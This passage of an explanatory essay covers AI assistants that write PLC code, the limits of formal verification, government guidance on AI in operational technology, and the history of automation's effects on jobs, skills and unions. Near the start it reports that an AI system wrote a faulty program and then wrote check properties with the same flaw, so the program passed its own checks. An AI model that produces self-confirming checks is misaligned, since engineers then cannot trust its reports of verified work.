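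But the checker can only test a program against the properties it is given. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, a machine had to release a part before the next device could confirm receiving it. The AI system wrote a program that waited for the confirmation before releasing the part, and then wrote properties with the same mistake. The program passed its checks even though it would have left the machine waiting forever.

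Timers are another weakness. Tu and colleagues ran a model checker on 32 programs with on-delay timers, and it could not prove or disprove any of their 174 properties. This is a serious gap, at least in the checker they used, because timers are among the most common elements of PLC programs. Until recently it was also hard to compare checkers because researchers evaluated them on private sets of programs, as Dantas and Cordeiro (2026) note in *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3*. Dantas and Cordeiro published 50 programs with known answers, including ladder diagrams, so that others can compare tools directly.

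Running the program and sending the errors back to the model seems more promising. Tu and colleagues added this step to a system that already checked the specification and compiled the code, and with one inexpensive model the average score inside existing projects rose from 44 to 54. Their employers, the appliance maker Midea and its robotics subsidiary KUKA, use the system internally, and project teams reported a 45 percent cut in development time.

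Other groups have had less success with the same system. When Kim and colleagues adapted it for GPT-5.5, it did worse than the model alone in four of six task categories. Chen and colleagues' version, with GPT-4o, passed 46 percent of tasks, compared with 73 percent for the model alone. Both groups changed the system to fit their own tests and limited its budget, so their results don't prove that it fails at KUKA. But they do mean the 45 percent figure, which comes from the company's own teams, needs independent confirmation.

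### What suppliers have shipped

The largest suppliers already sell AI assistants for engineers. According to *The PLC Will Not Die*, an article by Nikki Gonzales in Packaging World, Siemens ships one that writes controller code and operator screens from plain-language requests. Rockwell, which owns Allen-Bradley, has built one with Microsoft that writes ladder logic and explains programs engineers have inherited. CODESYS, which makes PLC software for many brands of hardware, lets an AI model connect to its programming tool to write and test code. Beckhoff also offers engineering assistance. None of these products replaces the program running in the controller.

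Other systems are less mature. ABB is building Spec2Control into its engineering tools. For the Hannover trade fair in April 2026, Rockwell Automation announced a demonstration in which AI would generate control logic and test it on a simulated factory. Engineers using simulation tools normally have to turn the model into controller code themselves, and Rockwell aimed to remove that slow step. The company presented the system as a preview, so the announcement isn't evidence that factories use it.

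Engineers also worry about where their data goes. A plant's programs and specifications can reveal how it makes its products, and would help an attacker plan damage. KUKA therefore runs openly available DeepSeek models on its own computers. Rockwell Automation (2025) has adapted a small NVIDIA model, which can run inside a factory, for its programming tool. The food company Cargill told Gonzales that it had pulled back from one supplier after learning that the supplier wanted to own the data and intellectual property from Cargill's projects.

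This secrecy also makes the models worse at the job, because they have little public PLC code to learn from. Differences between brands add to the problem. *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (2025), an earlier paper from Kersting and Benndorf's group, gives the example of a timer written for a Siemens controller that won't compile on a Mitsubishi one.

### The joint government principles

On December 3, 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published advice for owners of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets out four principles: understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The agencies use "operational technology" to mean systems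 that control physical equipment, including PLCs, DCSs and SCADA.

The guidance's firmest advice is about safety: large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions," because they can invent plausible but false information. It also advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to keep the ability to return a process to conventional automation or manual operation. Plants should send data out to the AI system instead of giving it a permanent connection into the control network, so that an intruder who took over the AI system would have no direct route to the controllers.

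According to CISA, plants typically use language models at the business levels, on data exported from the control network, and fault-prediction models closer to the machines. Some PLCs already run small models that recognize unusual behavior. CISA's definition of AI is broad enough to include ladder logic, so readers learn very little just from being told that a plant "uses AI".

The advice to keep a person involved works well for occasional setpoint changes but is much harder to follow for fast decisions. Like Bainbridge, CISA warns that operators may lose their manual skills, though it relies on them to catch the AI's mistakes.

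### Learning controllers or fixed logic?

Jordan Reynolds, Rockwell's vice president of AI and autonomy, wants AI to do more than write programs. In Control Global's *Everything automated will one day incorporate AI* (2025), he says the PLC will become "something like an adaptable learning controller." People would set goals, such as higher output or longer machine life, and a model trained on the plant's data would operate the sensors and actuators to achieve them. Such a model need not be generative AI, since it would produce control signals rather than text.

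Reynolds argues that engineers can't foresee every situation when they write a program, and that a learning system could adapt to changing conditions. It could also reduce the need for people who know how to adjust each machine, which matters as experienced staff retire. He expects the change to take years or even decades, with many failures along the way.

No program anticipates everything, and a learning controller has a similar weakness because its training data may contain few examples of the rare events that matter most. CISA points out that such cases are hard to capture, and that a model can become less accurate when a plant changes its production process. If the model also keeps learning, engineers can't assume that earlier tests still apply.

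Malyszko wants fixed PLC logic to keep its authority because it is predictable. He writes that when the code commands a valve to close, it closes every time. The valve itself may fail, but the controller does give the command every time, and an engineer can read the rule to find out why. It is much harder to find out why a trained model gave a particular output.

Plant owners have practical reasons for caution as well. Joe Zembas of Procter & Gamble told Gonzales that he wouldn't put an AI controller on a production line, because restarting a desktop computer takes only a minute, but stopping a line means lost production. Owners may also keep equipment for 20 to 50 years, so they need to know that somebody will be able to repair it long after today's AI models, and perhaps their makers, have gone. Acyr Borges, who runs a filling-machine company, said advertising AI in the controls would put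 his customers off. The first PLC makers avoided the word "computer" for the same reason.

Gonzales spoke to only a few people. She also works for Weintek USA, which sells operator screens, and recommends putting AI in the screen and leaving the PLC unchanged. But the owners she quotes weren't hostile to AI in general. Cargill, for example, directs all its AI work at helping people make decisions.

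Engineers have faced versions of this problem before. In *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants*, Gary Rathwell, a control engineer with more than 40 years' experience, describes a polyethylene reactor that ran under advanced control software from about 1980. If the software failed, the pressure could rise too fast for an operator to prevent a release powerful enough to break windows a mile away. An emergency shutdown would probably have destroyed the compressor building and killed everyone inside. The engineers therefore wrote automatic sequences that detected the plant's state and brought it to a safe condition.

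In that case, neither a human supervisor nor a simple "kill switch" would have been enough, and fixed logic provided the protection. Rathwell concludes that governments don't need to regulate AI in plants because engineers have controlled such risks for 50 years. His examples are weak support for this, since they all come from projects he led in which the precautions worked. He also calls for training and certification under "existing and new standards and regulations," which would itself require some regulation.

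The reactor example suggests a way to combine the two approaches. For the heated tank described earlier, a learning model could choose the temperature setpoint, a PID controller could hold it, and a fixed rule could reject any setpoint above 85 degrees. The separate safety system would still close the steam valve at 95 degrees. This resembles the supervisory control of 1959. The model could improve efficiency within the permitted range, but the arrangement would protect the tank only against dangers the engineers had foreseen.

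### Forecasts of the PLC's end

Gonzales traces the first prediction that the PLC would disappear to 1998, when a trade magazine quoted people who expected software on desktop computers to replace it. Siemens and Rockwell responded by selling software controllers. In the early 2000s the supposed successor was the programmable automation controller (PAC), which combined a PLC's functions with more of a computer's abilities. A survey in about 2008 found PACs in only about 5 percent of the applications that could have used them, while the PLC market kept growing.

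The current forecast comes from Vention, a Canadian automation company that sells a single controller for motion, vision and robots, with built-in AI. It announced a "post-PLC era," but told Gonzales that this was "not yet true for certified machine safety," which still needs separate hardware. Vention began full commercial shipping only in late 2025, and couldn't name a customer or give a performance figure because of confidentiality agreements.

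The earlier forecasts failed, which is a reason to doubt this one, but they were partly right. The people quoted in 1998 said that general-purpose computers could do a PLC's job, as Audi's servers and ExxonMobil's industrial PCs now do. In November 2026 Rockwell Automation (2026) introduced a controller built on an industrial PC, which can run other applications alongside the control program. But the forecasters wrongly expected the established makers to lose the business. Gonzales predicts that the PLC will never die because it absorbs each new technology, but this prediction is hard to disprove if suppliers can call almost any controller a PLC.

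A learning controller would also be a bigger change than the PC or the PAC. Those replaced the hardware or added functions, but engineers still wrote the rules. If a trained model chose the actions, engineers would need new ways to test a machine and explain its behavior, so the PLC's survival since 1998 doesn't show that it would also survive learning controllers. For now, the large suppliers mostly use AI to help engineers write PLC programs.

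## What factory automation did to jobs and skills

A job usually consists of several tasks, and new control equipment rarely affects them all equally. *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, a chapter in a 1984 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), gives the example of a spot welder. A robot can take over the whole job if the worker only welds, but part of the job remains if the worker also repairs the welding guns. The robot also creates work, because somebody has to program and maintain it.

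### How control by software changed the work

When a plant replaced its relay panels with PLCs, its maintenance electricians did much less wiring and, as at Hydra-matic, fewer repairs. Electronic Servicing & Technology reported in 1980 that reprogramming a controller sometimes took 10 to 15 minutes, compared with days for rewiring relays. But a fault could now be in the program as well as the wiring or the machine, so electricians had to understand all three. Software has since become a larger part of the job, as a troubled software upgrade at ExxonMobil's resin plant showed.

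The PLC changed little for the people who ran relay-controlled machines. They still loaded parts, pressed Start and watched for trouble while the PLC, instead of relays, handled the sequence. Machinists lost far more of their work to numerical control (NC), in which a program directs the movements of a machine tool such as a lathe. On a conventional lathe, the machinist planned the cuts and guided the tool, but with NC a programmer in an office often did the planning, and the machinist loaded the metal and supervised the cutting.

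Operators in process plants moved away from the equipment before computers arrived, when companies built central control rooms for pneumatic instruments. Computers then reduced their freedom to run the plant in their own way. David Leeming, an engineer at a British agrochemical company, told Walker that the company used computer control partly because its five shifts had run the plant in five different ways. Another engineer said that automation and SCADA reduced the number of people needed to run plants in the water industry. The remaining operators still had to take over when the automatic system failed, which is why Bainbridge worried about their skills.

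Automation also changed engineers' work. Electrical engineers had handled sequences and instrument engineers continuous measurements, but the two groups began working together once PLCs could read 4–20 mA signals. One aircraft manufacturer stopped building full-size models to check the layout of pipes and tested it on a computer instead. This moved the work from the skilled production workers who had built the models to the engineers and technicians who ran the simulations.

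### Who was allowed to program PLCs

Modicon had designed its programming panel so that plant electricians could use it. Whether they were allowed to depended on the plant.

The British steel industry was relatively open. David Young, who worked in it for more than 40 years, told Walker that anyone who could follow the rungs of a ladder diagram could quickly add a contact or a new function. Plant and maintenance engineers often made such changes on the spot, sometimes at the request of the people who ran the process.

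At Leeming's company, only professional engineers had access to the PLC programs. Technicians got printouts to help them find faults. They could change settings on some of the other digital controllers, and the company trained them to understand the consequences. A chemical company had good reason to be stricter, since an unrecorded change could be dangerous, but the rule also denied technicians access to part of their own equipment.

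Open access caused problems. John Pittwood, another of the engineers Walker interviewed, said that engineers and technicians often kept their own copies of a program, which frequently differed, and loaded them when something went wrong. Documentation was poor because people had written many of the programs on the plant floor. The water industry later adopted systems that recorded every change and who had made it.

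Walker spoke to only a few senior engineers, so these accounts show how much practice varied but not how common each arrangement was. Madison College teaches programming to apprentice electricians in Wisconsin. Its course *Industrial Electrician Programmable Logic Controllers 3* requires them to enter program instructions, predict the result and make the instructions work with other routines. However, their employers may still restrict the programming they do at work.

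None of this evidence suggests that production operators commonly wrote PLC programs. But they had not wired the relay panels either, so they did not lose that work to the PLC the way machinists lost planning to NC.

### The 1984 case studies

The most detailed American study of the subject from this period is OTA's *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment*, from the same 1984 report. "Programmable automation" was the government's term for computer-controlled manufacturing equipment. The study covered NC, robots, computer-aided design, automated materials handling, management information systems and flexible manufacturing systems, which link several machine tools under one computer. It did not cover PLCs separately, although such equipment often contained them.

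Two researchers spent three to eight days at each of three large manufacturers and up to a day at each of seven small metalworking shops in Connecticut with 10 to 200 employees each.

| Site | Main equipment | Work that became better | Work that became worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven small shops | NC machine tools | Machining by people who also wrote programs | Machining by skilled workers who didn't |
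| Agricultural equipment maker | Flexible manufacturing system, automated materials handling | Maintenance | Operating the flexible system |
| Aircraft maker | NC, computer-aided design | Early design work | Machining and, in future, later design work |
| Car maker | 64 robots, mostly for spot welding | Maintenance; less heavy hand welding | Assembling parts of the body |

The owners of the small shops all said NC let them use less skilled workers. One recalled spending "half my life on my hands and knees begging somebody to stay" and said NC had reduced this dependence. The owners still needed some highly skilled people, and most preferred machinists who had trained on conventional machines. Less experienced workers generally liked NC, while experienced machinists disliked it unless they took part in programming.

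Maintenance workers had the opposite experience. "This new technology is scary as hell, but I love it," said an electrician at the agricultural equipment company. Most of the electricians there thought finding a fault now took more skill, while the repair was often easier because they only had to replace a circuit board. They also worked under more pressure, since one broken machine could stop everything connected to it. Many felt their training was inadequate.

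Operators of the company's flexible system alternated between boredom and pressure. Frequent breakdowns also cost them money. At a good pace, they earned a bonus that brought their pay to about 130 percent of the base rate, but they earned only the standard rate while the machines were down.

At the car plant, robots took over welding jobs that had exposed people to showers of sparks. The workers who repaired the welding equipment now maintained electrical, hydraulic and robotic systems and programmed the robots. But production workers who had assembled parts of the car body at their own pace now had to keep up with an automated line. OTA attributed this to the layout rather than the robots. Managers had arranged the stations in series with very few spare parts between them, so a delay at one station soon reached the next.

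These findings are good evidence of what can happen, but not of how often. The researchers chose companies that were advanced users of the technology, and managers or unions selected many of the interviewees, including all 18 workers from the agricultural equipment company. The researchers had made no earlier visit for comparison, so they relied on people's memories of what their jobs had been like. Still, managers and workers often described the same changes, and the shop owners had no obvious reason to exaggerate when they said they had bought NC partly to depend less on skilled labor.

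### The deskilling argument

Deskilling is a change in a job that reduces the skill or judgment it requires. In the 1970s and 1980s, several writers argued that deskilling was often a purpose of automation and not just a side effect. They drew on Harry Braverman's 1974 book *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, which argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution to control both.

The historian David Noble applied this argument to machine tools. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to automate them. In record-playback, the machine recorded the movements while a machinist made the first part by hand, then repeated them. In NC, a programmer worked out the movements from a drawing. Noble argued that industry dropped record-playback largely because it left the machinist in charge of the program, while NC moved the program into an office under management's control.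 In his view, both technologies were workable, and managers and the US Air Force, which paid for much of NC's development, chose between them partly for reasons of power.

Harley Shaiken, an MIT researcher and former machinist, made a similar case from visits to factories. He argued that managers selected and designed computer systems to make themselves less reliant on workers' judgment, which left many jobs more closely monitored and more stressful. He thought designers could have built the same technology around workers' skills instead.

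*Inside the New Automation* (Myatt, 1987), an article in a socialist magazine, extended the argument from individual machines to factory networks. Myatt wrote that once a lathe's controller could send data to another computer, every work station could have the electronic equivalent of a foreman watching constantly. Myatt also agreed with Shaiken that there was no technical reason workers couldn't control their own work.

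There are two main objections to this argument. One is that Noble's explanation can understate NC's technical advantages. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, and a machinist can't record a movement that is too difficult to make by hand. *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* says that manufacturers considered NC necessary or preferable for some complex parts, such as ships' propellers. This doesn't rule out the motive Noble described, and record-playback might have worked well for simpler parts.

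The other objection is that the same equipment can support very different jobs. OTA concluded that the technology itself did not require a particular way of organizing work. By the mid-1970s, NC machines had their own computers, so operators could edit or even write programs at the machine. OTA recommended that operators do this programming unless the program was too complex, and that machinists spend time in the programming department. Each recommendation already existed in a limited form in at least one of the seven shops. Researchers who compared two flexible manufacturing systems in West Germany found that one company had divided the work into three types of job and the other into five.

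A University of Manchester project tried to bring back something close to record-playback. The operator would program a flexible system by making the first batch of parts. Skeptics told OTA that unless the parts changed often, the operator would then have no more to do than on any other system.

Noble and Shaiken agreed that managers had a choice and argued that they usually chose control, so the second objection is correct but does not contradict them. The case studies support their argument, since OTA found that managers at every company wanted more control over production. OTA found only limited evidence that giving workers more freedom would make them more productive, and beyond a certain point that freedom conflicted with how owners wanted to run their businesses.

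The argument describes factory work as a whole less well, because many maintenance workers gained skills while machinists who lost the planning of their work were deskilled. OTA's employment chapter distinguishes the depth of a skill, such as a machinist's knowledge of cutting metal, from its breadth. Programmable automation generally reduced the depth a task required, but maintenance workers needed more breadth because the machines they serviced combined mechanical, electrical and electronic parts. At the car plant, the proportion of skilled maintenance workers rose partly because there were fewer production workers, so the average skill level could rise even if many remaining production jobs became worse.

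### Zuboff and the control room at Thunder Bay

The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff studied people whose work shifted from direct contact with a process to working through data. In a 1982 article that OTA cites, she called this "computer-mediated" work. Her 1988 book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, drew partly on visits to pulp mills, where experienced operators had judged the process by sound, color, smell and touch. After the mills installed computer controls, the operators sat in a control room and had to infer the condition of the process from on-screen numbers that many at first did not trust.

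Zuboff saw gains in this as well as losses. Operators who learned to interpret the data could understand the whole process and suggest improvements, which had been difficult from one position beside the equipment. She distinguished using computers to automate work from using them to "informate" it, or produce information that workers could learn from. But knowledge of the whole process had been part of managers' authority, and some managers were reluctant to share it.

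*Grain Terminal Automation* (Novek, 1988) describes what happened when both sides wanted that knowledge. At Cargill's grain terminal in Thunder Bay, Ontario, a superintendent tracked the storage bins on a blackboard and telephoned instructions to workers, who moved the grain using hand-operated controls. Starting in 1978, Cargill replaced this method with a central computer that let operators see the contents of every bin and send grain through the terminal from a keyboard, much as on a SCADA system.

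Managers had given instructions and workers had carried them out, but on the computer, giving an instruction also carried it out. Cargill first planned to staff the control room only with managers. The union objected, and in 1982 the two sides created a new job, control room operator, at the top of the union pay scale. It required a high school education or the equivalent and six months' training. On each shift, an operator and a supervisor sat side by side. The operator controlled the unloading, cleaning and storage of grain, and the supervisor controlled the loading of ships. One operator said that as much as 90 percent of their work was the same.

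Grain came in different types, grades and conditions, so the operators had to decide which bins to use, how to clean and blend it, and when to override the automatic routes. A Cargill vice president praised their knowledge and competence, but in January 1986 an arbitration board rejected the union's request for a second operator to replace the supervisor.

Novek's case supports Zuboff's claim that computer control can give workers broader responsibilities. It also shows that managers did not have full control over how the jobs were divided, because Cargill had wanted all of the control room and settled for half. Myatt had predicted that networked computers would eliminate lower managers, but the number of salaried managers at the Thunder Bay terminal rose from five to 13, partly because the terminal now ran more shifts. One terminal can't disprove a prediction about car factories, but it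 shows that supervisors can take over work from operators as well as lose it to computers.

### The employment forecasts of 1984

*Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* predicted that the change in employment "will not be precipitous." Programmable automation would reduce the number of manufacturing jobs but would not necessarily cause significant national unemployment in the 1980s or 1990s. The companies that made the automation equipment would create fewer jobs than their customers eliminated. The chapter predicted that the effects would be worst in places that depended on one declining industry, especially around the Great Lakes, where car factories were already losing sales to imports.

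The slow spread of the technology was a good reason for caution. NC had existed since the early 1950s, yet only 0.5 percent of machine tools in American metalworking used it in 1968, and only 4.7 percent in 1983. The labor force was also growing more slowly, so the economy needed fewer new jobs each year.

The economist Wassily Leontief had been more pessimistic. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) quotes him as saying that machines would replace more and more workers and that he did not see how new industries could employ everyone who wanted a job. But in 1984 he and Faye Duchin modeled the spread of computers through the economy and found that significant unemployment was unlikely before 2000, as long as workers could move into the occupations and industries that needed them.

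OTA's national forecast was broadly right. Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.5 percent in 1984 to 4 percent in 2000, despite the spread of PLCs, robots and personal computers. Manufacturing employment peaked at about 19.5 million in 1979 and was still about 17.3 million in 2000. It then fell steeply, to 11.5 million in 2010, and was still below 13 million in 2025.

Manufacturing output roughly doubled between 1979 and 2007, though it has not grown since. Automation is part of the reason fewer people produced more, but much of the measured growth came from computers and electronics, where statisticians count a faster chip as more output. Average output per worker also rises when the least efficient factories close, or when a factory hires an outside company to do its cleaning, because the cleaners no longer count as manufacturing workers.

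Short periods are even harder to interpret. Myatt quotes the economist Lester Thurow's figures for 1978 to 1984, when total US output rose 14 percent while employers cut blue-collar jobs by 6.6 percent. Those years included two recessions, and companies that laid people off in a recession sometimes bought machines instead of rehiring them. That makes it difficult to say whether the recessions or the machines eliminated those jobs.

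### What robots did to local employment

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo tried to isolate the effect of industrial robots, which they defined as reprogrammable machines that can do several kinds of manual task without an operator. The number of these robots in the United States rose by about one for every thousand workers between 1993 and 2007.

In their model, robots affect employment in opposite directions. They replace workers in some tasks, which reduces the demand for labor. They also make goods cheaper, so customers buy more and companies need more people for the tasks robots can't do. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

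To measure the result, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from the industries it had before robots became common. Suppose an industry adds ten robots for every thousand of its workers. A zone with 20 percent of its jobs in that industry would have an exposure of:

0.20 × 10 = 2 robots per thousand workers

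A zone with only 2 percent of its jobs there would have an exposure of 0.2. If employment then fell more in the first zone, robots might be the reason.

American industries might have bought robots because they were already struggling, which would make the robots look more harmful than they were. The economists therefore based their measure on how quickly the same industries added robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. They also checked that the more exposed zones had not already been doing worse between 1970 and 1990.

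| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Within a commuting zone | Across the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population with a job | Down 0.39 percentage points | Down 0.2 percentage points |
| Wages | Down 0.77% | Down 0.42% |
| Jobs lost per robot | About 6 | About 3.3 |

The local loss includes people who did not work near a robot, such as shop and construction workers whose customers had less money to spend. The national figures are smaller because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods, and less certain because they depend on the model's assumptions about trade between zones. An earlier working-paper version gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 points for employment and 0.25 to 0.5 percent for wages.

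The estimate implies a modest loss for the country as a whole. There were about 120 million workers in the early 1990s, so one robot per thousand workers is 120,000 robots. At 3.3 jobs lost per robot, that comes to roughly 400,000 jobs. Manufacturing lost nearly 3 million jobs between 1993 and 2007. Even if all the jobs lost to robots had been in manufacturing, they would account for only about one in seven of those losses.

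Other studies are more favorable to robots. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in several countries and found that robots increased productivity and wages but reduced employment among low-skilled workers. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues reported in 2021 that robots displaced manufacturing jobs but that new jobs in services fully offset the loss. Existing factory workers often stayed and took on new tasks, while young people found fewer openings in factories.

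The American and German studies both found fewer manufacturing jobs where there were more robots, but their results differ on whether the rest of the local economy made up for the loss. Both results could be right. The studies used similar methods, but German companies more often kept their existing workers, and the effect of a technology may depend on what employers do with the people it displaces.

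### Why the effect of PLCs is harder to measure

These estimates are for robots, so they don't apply directly to PLCs. The economists' definition of a robot excludes single-purpose machines such as conveyors, which many PLCs control. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no negative effect on employment from other kinds of capital or information technology, but this doesn't rule out such an effect from PLCs. They did not measure PLCs separately, and their study begins around 1990, when factories had been using PLCs for 20 years.

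The right baseline for judging the PLC's effect on jobs is also unclear. Most early PLCs replaced relay panels on machines that were already automatic, so the immediate saving was in wiring and repair. Over time, cheap and flexible control made it worthwhile to automate other jobs, but those jobs also required motors, sensors and often robots. If a PLC-controlled robot and conveyor together replace three people, there is no meaningful way to divide the job losses among the devices.

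The timing is evidence against PLCs being the main cause of the fall in manufacturing employment. PLC sales grew rapidly in the 1980s, when factory jobs declined only slowly. The collapse after 2000 coincided with a surge of imports from China and, later, a deep recession. Automation could still have contributed, because its effects may take years to appear. It could also have saved jobs by keeping some American factories competitive. *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* considered this possible in the car industry, even if total employment there fell. According to the chapter, changes in demand and trade had far more influence on employment than production technology did.

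The grain terminal at Thunder Bay shows how much automation's effect on jobs can depend on demand. Automation cut the number of hourly workers needed to run one shift from about 60 to 31. Novek found that Cargill nevertheless kept about 60 permanent workers because it could now run up to three shifts a day, and the terminal's annual grain volume rose from 875,000 to 1.3 million tonnes. Maintenance and electronics staff increased from six to 17. The only people to lose their jobs were about two dozen temporary workers who had done what a union official called "hard lousy work," unloading boxcars by hand.

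By 1988 a slump in the grain trade was threatening the permanent jobs as well. If the terminal had gone back to a single shift, it would have needed only about half its hourly workers. The slump would have been the immediate cause of the layoffs, but before automation a single shift would have employed all of those workers.

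## How unions, governments and the public responded to factory automation

The union at Thunder Bay fought over who would operate Cargill's new computer, and North American unions often responded to automation this way. They seldom tried to keep machines out of a plant, but they bargained, went to arbitration and sometimes struck over the terms. The public argued about automation most intensely in the early 1960s, several years before the first programmable controller. Hardly any of the controversy, union or public, was about PLCs, distributed control systems or SCADA by name.

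### The alarm of the early 1960s

By 1962, people in labor relations used the word "automation" for almost anything that put workers out of a job. Killingsworth (1962), in *Industrial Relations and Automation*, gave the example of the meatpacker Armour, which agreed with two unions in 1959 to put $500,000 into an "Automation Fund" and set up a committee on helping displaced workers. Armour had just closed six plants and let about 5,000 people go, but it had closed the plants because they were obsolete, and its production used scarcely any automatic equipment. Killingsworth, a labor relations professor, thought the widespread belief that automation threatened jobs had changed what unions asked for, whatever automation's real effect on jobs was.

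High unemployment made the belief plausible. The rate had risen from about 3 percent at the end of the Korean War to around 5.5 percent in the early 1960s. In *Confronting Automation*, the historian McGee describes a growing "automation panic" in the press and among the public as computers began to direct assembly lines and do secretarial work.

The most radical response came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), which sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson that March. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science publisher Gerard Piel and the economist Robert Theobald drafted the memorandum. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin, the president of the packinghouse workers' union and James Boggs, a Detroit auto worker. The three revolutions were in weapons,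 human rights and "cybernation," the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

The memorandum started from the fact that most people could buy goods only because they had jobs. If machines could make almost unlimited goods with less and less labor, the people they replaced would lose their incomes and buy less, which would put others out of work. The committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked. It favored more cybernation but proposed using the government's licensing power to regulate the pace.

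As evidence, the committee cited growth in output per hour of more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963. It said a machine could now cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced, and estimated that 8 million people wanted jobs, twice the official count of the unemployed. But three years of fast productivity growth were weak evidence of a revolution, because productivity often rises quickly as an economy recovers from a recession, as the American economy did after 1961.

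The White House sent a polite reply that mentioned Johnson's antipoverty program and a commission he had asked Congress to create. *Beyond Automation* (1964), an article in the socialist magazine Monthly Review, accepted the analysis but argued that capitalism couldn't solve the problem. *To get the whole world out of bed*, in the conservative journal Modern Age, scornfully called the signers "our Triple Revolutionaries."

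### The automation commission

Congress created the commission in August 1964, when automation was "the topic of the day," as The New York Review of Books put it. Its 14 members included Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, Joseph Beirne, president of the Communications Workers of America, and Albert Hayes, a former president of the Machinists' union. The heads of IBM, Texas Instruments and Polaroid also served. IBM's Thomas Watson Jr. dissociated himself from any recommendation that involved computers, because his company sold them.

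*Technology and the American Economy* (National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, 1966) rejected the idea that the country was about to have more productive capacity than it could use. Output per hour had grown by 2 percent a year before 1947, a rate that would double it in about 36 years, and by 3.2 percent a year since, which would double it in about 22. The commission considered this a substantial increase but not a sharp break with the past.

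It blamed high unemployment on weak demand. To keep unemployment steady, output has to grow fast enough to employ new workers as well as those whom higher productivity would otherwise make unnecessary:

Required growth = productivity growth + labor force growth − fall in average hours

If productivity rises by 3 percent a year, the labor force grows by 1.5 percent and average hours fall by 0.5 percent, output must grow by 4 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising. From 1953 to 1960 output grew by only 2.4 percent a year. The commission calculated that growth 0.4 percentage points higher would have kept unemployment from rising. After 1960 growth averaged slightly more than 4.5 percent, and unemployment fell from 5.6 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965. It was 3.8 percent when the report came out in February 1966, according to Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog.

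This fall in unemployment is good evidence for the commission's explanation, because productivity was still rising. Growing spending on the Vietnam War complicates that evidence, since the Triple Revolution memorandum had argued that military spending concealed how few workers the economy needed. But unemployment had begun to fall after tax cuts in early 1964, before the war had much effect on the economy.

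The commission accepted that machines put people out of work. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work," it wrote, meaning that a miner could lose a job even while the country had plenty for people to do. It recommended that the government employ people who couldn't find other work, help families move out of declining areas, provide 14 years of free education and set a minimum family income. The commission rejected the memorandum's forecast but endorsed a milder version of the memorandum's main proposal.

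Reuther, Beirne and Hayes signed the report but complained that it lacked "the tone of urgency" the subject required. They also wanted national economic planning. Two of the business members, from American Electric Power and Texas Instruments, objected that it included too little about the benefits of technology. The sociologist Daniel Bell, another member, later wrote that the cybernetic revolution "quickly proved to be illusory," according to *The Triple Revolution*, an encyclopedia article on the memorandum of the same name.

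When General Motors issued its specification for a programmable controller in June 1968, unemployment was below 4 percent and the national debate over automation had lost much of its urgency. The people who had feared automation a few years earlier were thinking of computers, automatic machine tools and self-regulating plants, and no PLC was yet in use.

### What unions asked for in return

In *Fear and Loathing in the Electronic Workplace*, Glenn Watts, Beirne's successor at the CWA, told the reporter White (1984) that for more than 40 years the union had said "we welcome automation," provided that its members shared in the higher productivity and profit. Donald Ephlin, who ran the UAW's General Motors department, also said his union favored new technology. White explains that unions in shrinking industries had usually reasoned that the whole industry might die without higher productivity,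 and that losing some jobs was better than losing all of them.

OTA's *Automation and the Workplace* (1983), an earlier publication from the congressional study of programmable automation, includes a paper by Markley Roberts of the AFL-CIO, the national federation of unions. He listed what some contracts promised:

| Employer and union | Protection |
|---|---|
| General Motors and the UAW | Notice of permanent layoffs caused by technology, and training for a new job |
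| Kennecott Copper and the Steelworkers | No layoffs of people whose jobs new technology eliminated |
| American Can and the Steelworkers | 12 months' notice of permanent layoffs caused by technology |
| General Electric and the Electrical Workers, 1982 | 60 days' notice of a robot or automated machine, and the old rate of pay for up to 26 weeks in a new job |

Kennecott's terms were the most protective, because the company could reduce its workforce only as people retired or left. General Electric's gave less security, since a worker who moved to a lower-paid job could take a pay cut after six months. AT&T and its former local companies made a broader promise in the early 1980s. They agreed that if new technology eliminated a worker's job, the company would pay to retrain that worker for another job there.

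Most union members had weaker protection. In January 1980 the government surveyed contracts that each covered at least 1,000 workers. About 1.2 million of the 6.6 million workers in the survey, or 18 percent, had contracts requiring notice of technological change. The share was 46 percent in the industry group that included cars and aircraft. Contracts requiring notice of layoffs covered 45 percent of all the workers, but a layoff notice may arrive long after a company has chosen its machines.

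Federal labor officials and courts generally required employers to bargain with unions over automation's effects on workers, but not over whether to automate. Unions therefore bargained mainly over pay, notice, transfers and retraining.

Roberts also cited a study by Doris McLaughlin, who found that the people she interviewed blamed employers' representatives, particularly middle managers, more often than unions for obstructing new technology. The AFL-CIO had an interest in publicizing this finding, but McLaughlin was a university researcher who did the study for the National Science Foundation.

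### Who would run the controls

Even when unions agreed to accept machines, they could still disagree with employers about who would do the remaining work. Killingsworth describes a rubber plant that fully automated one of its mixing machines. Workers had weighed the materials and pulled the levers, but now someone only had to insert a punched card, set some dials, press a button and watch for trouble. The company gave these tasks to a supervisor in a booth several hundred feet away. The union wanted one of its members to have them, but the arbitrator ruled for the company because supervisors had long done similar work on the plant's semiautomatic equipment. In 1961 the Rubber Workers persuaded two large companies to promise not to use automation to take jobs away from the union's members.

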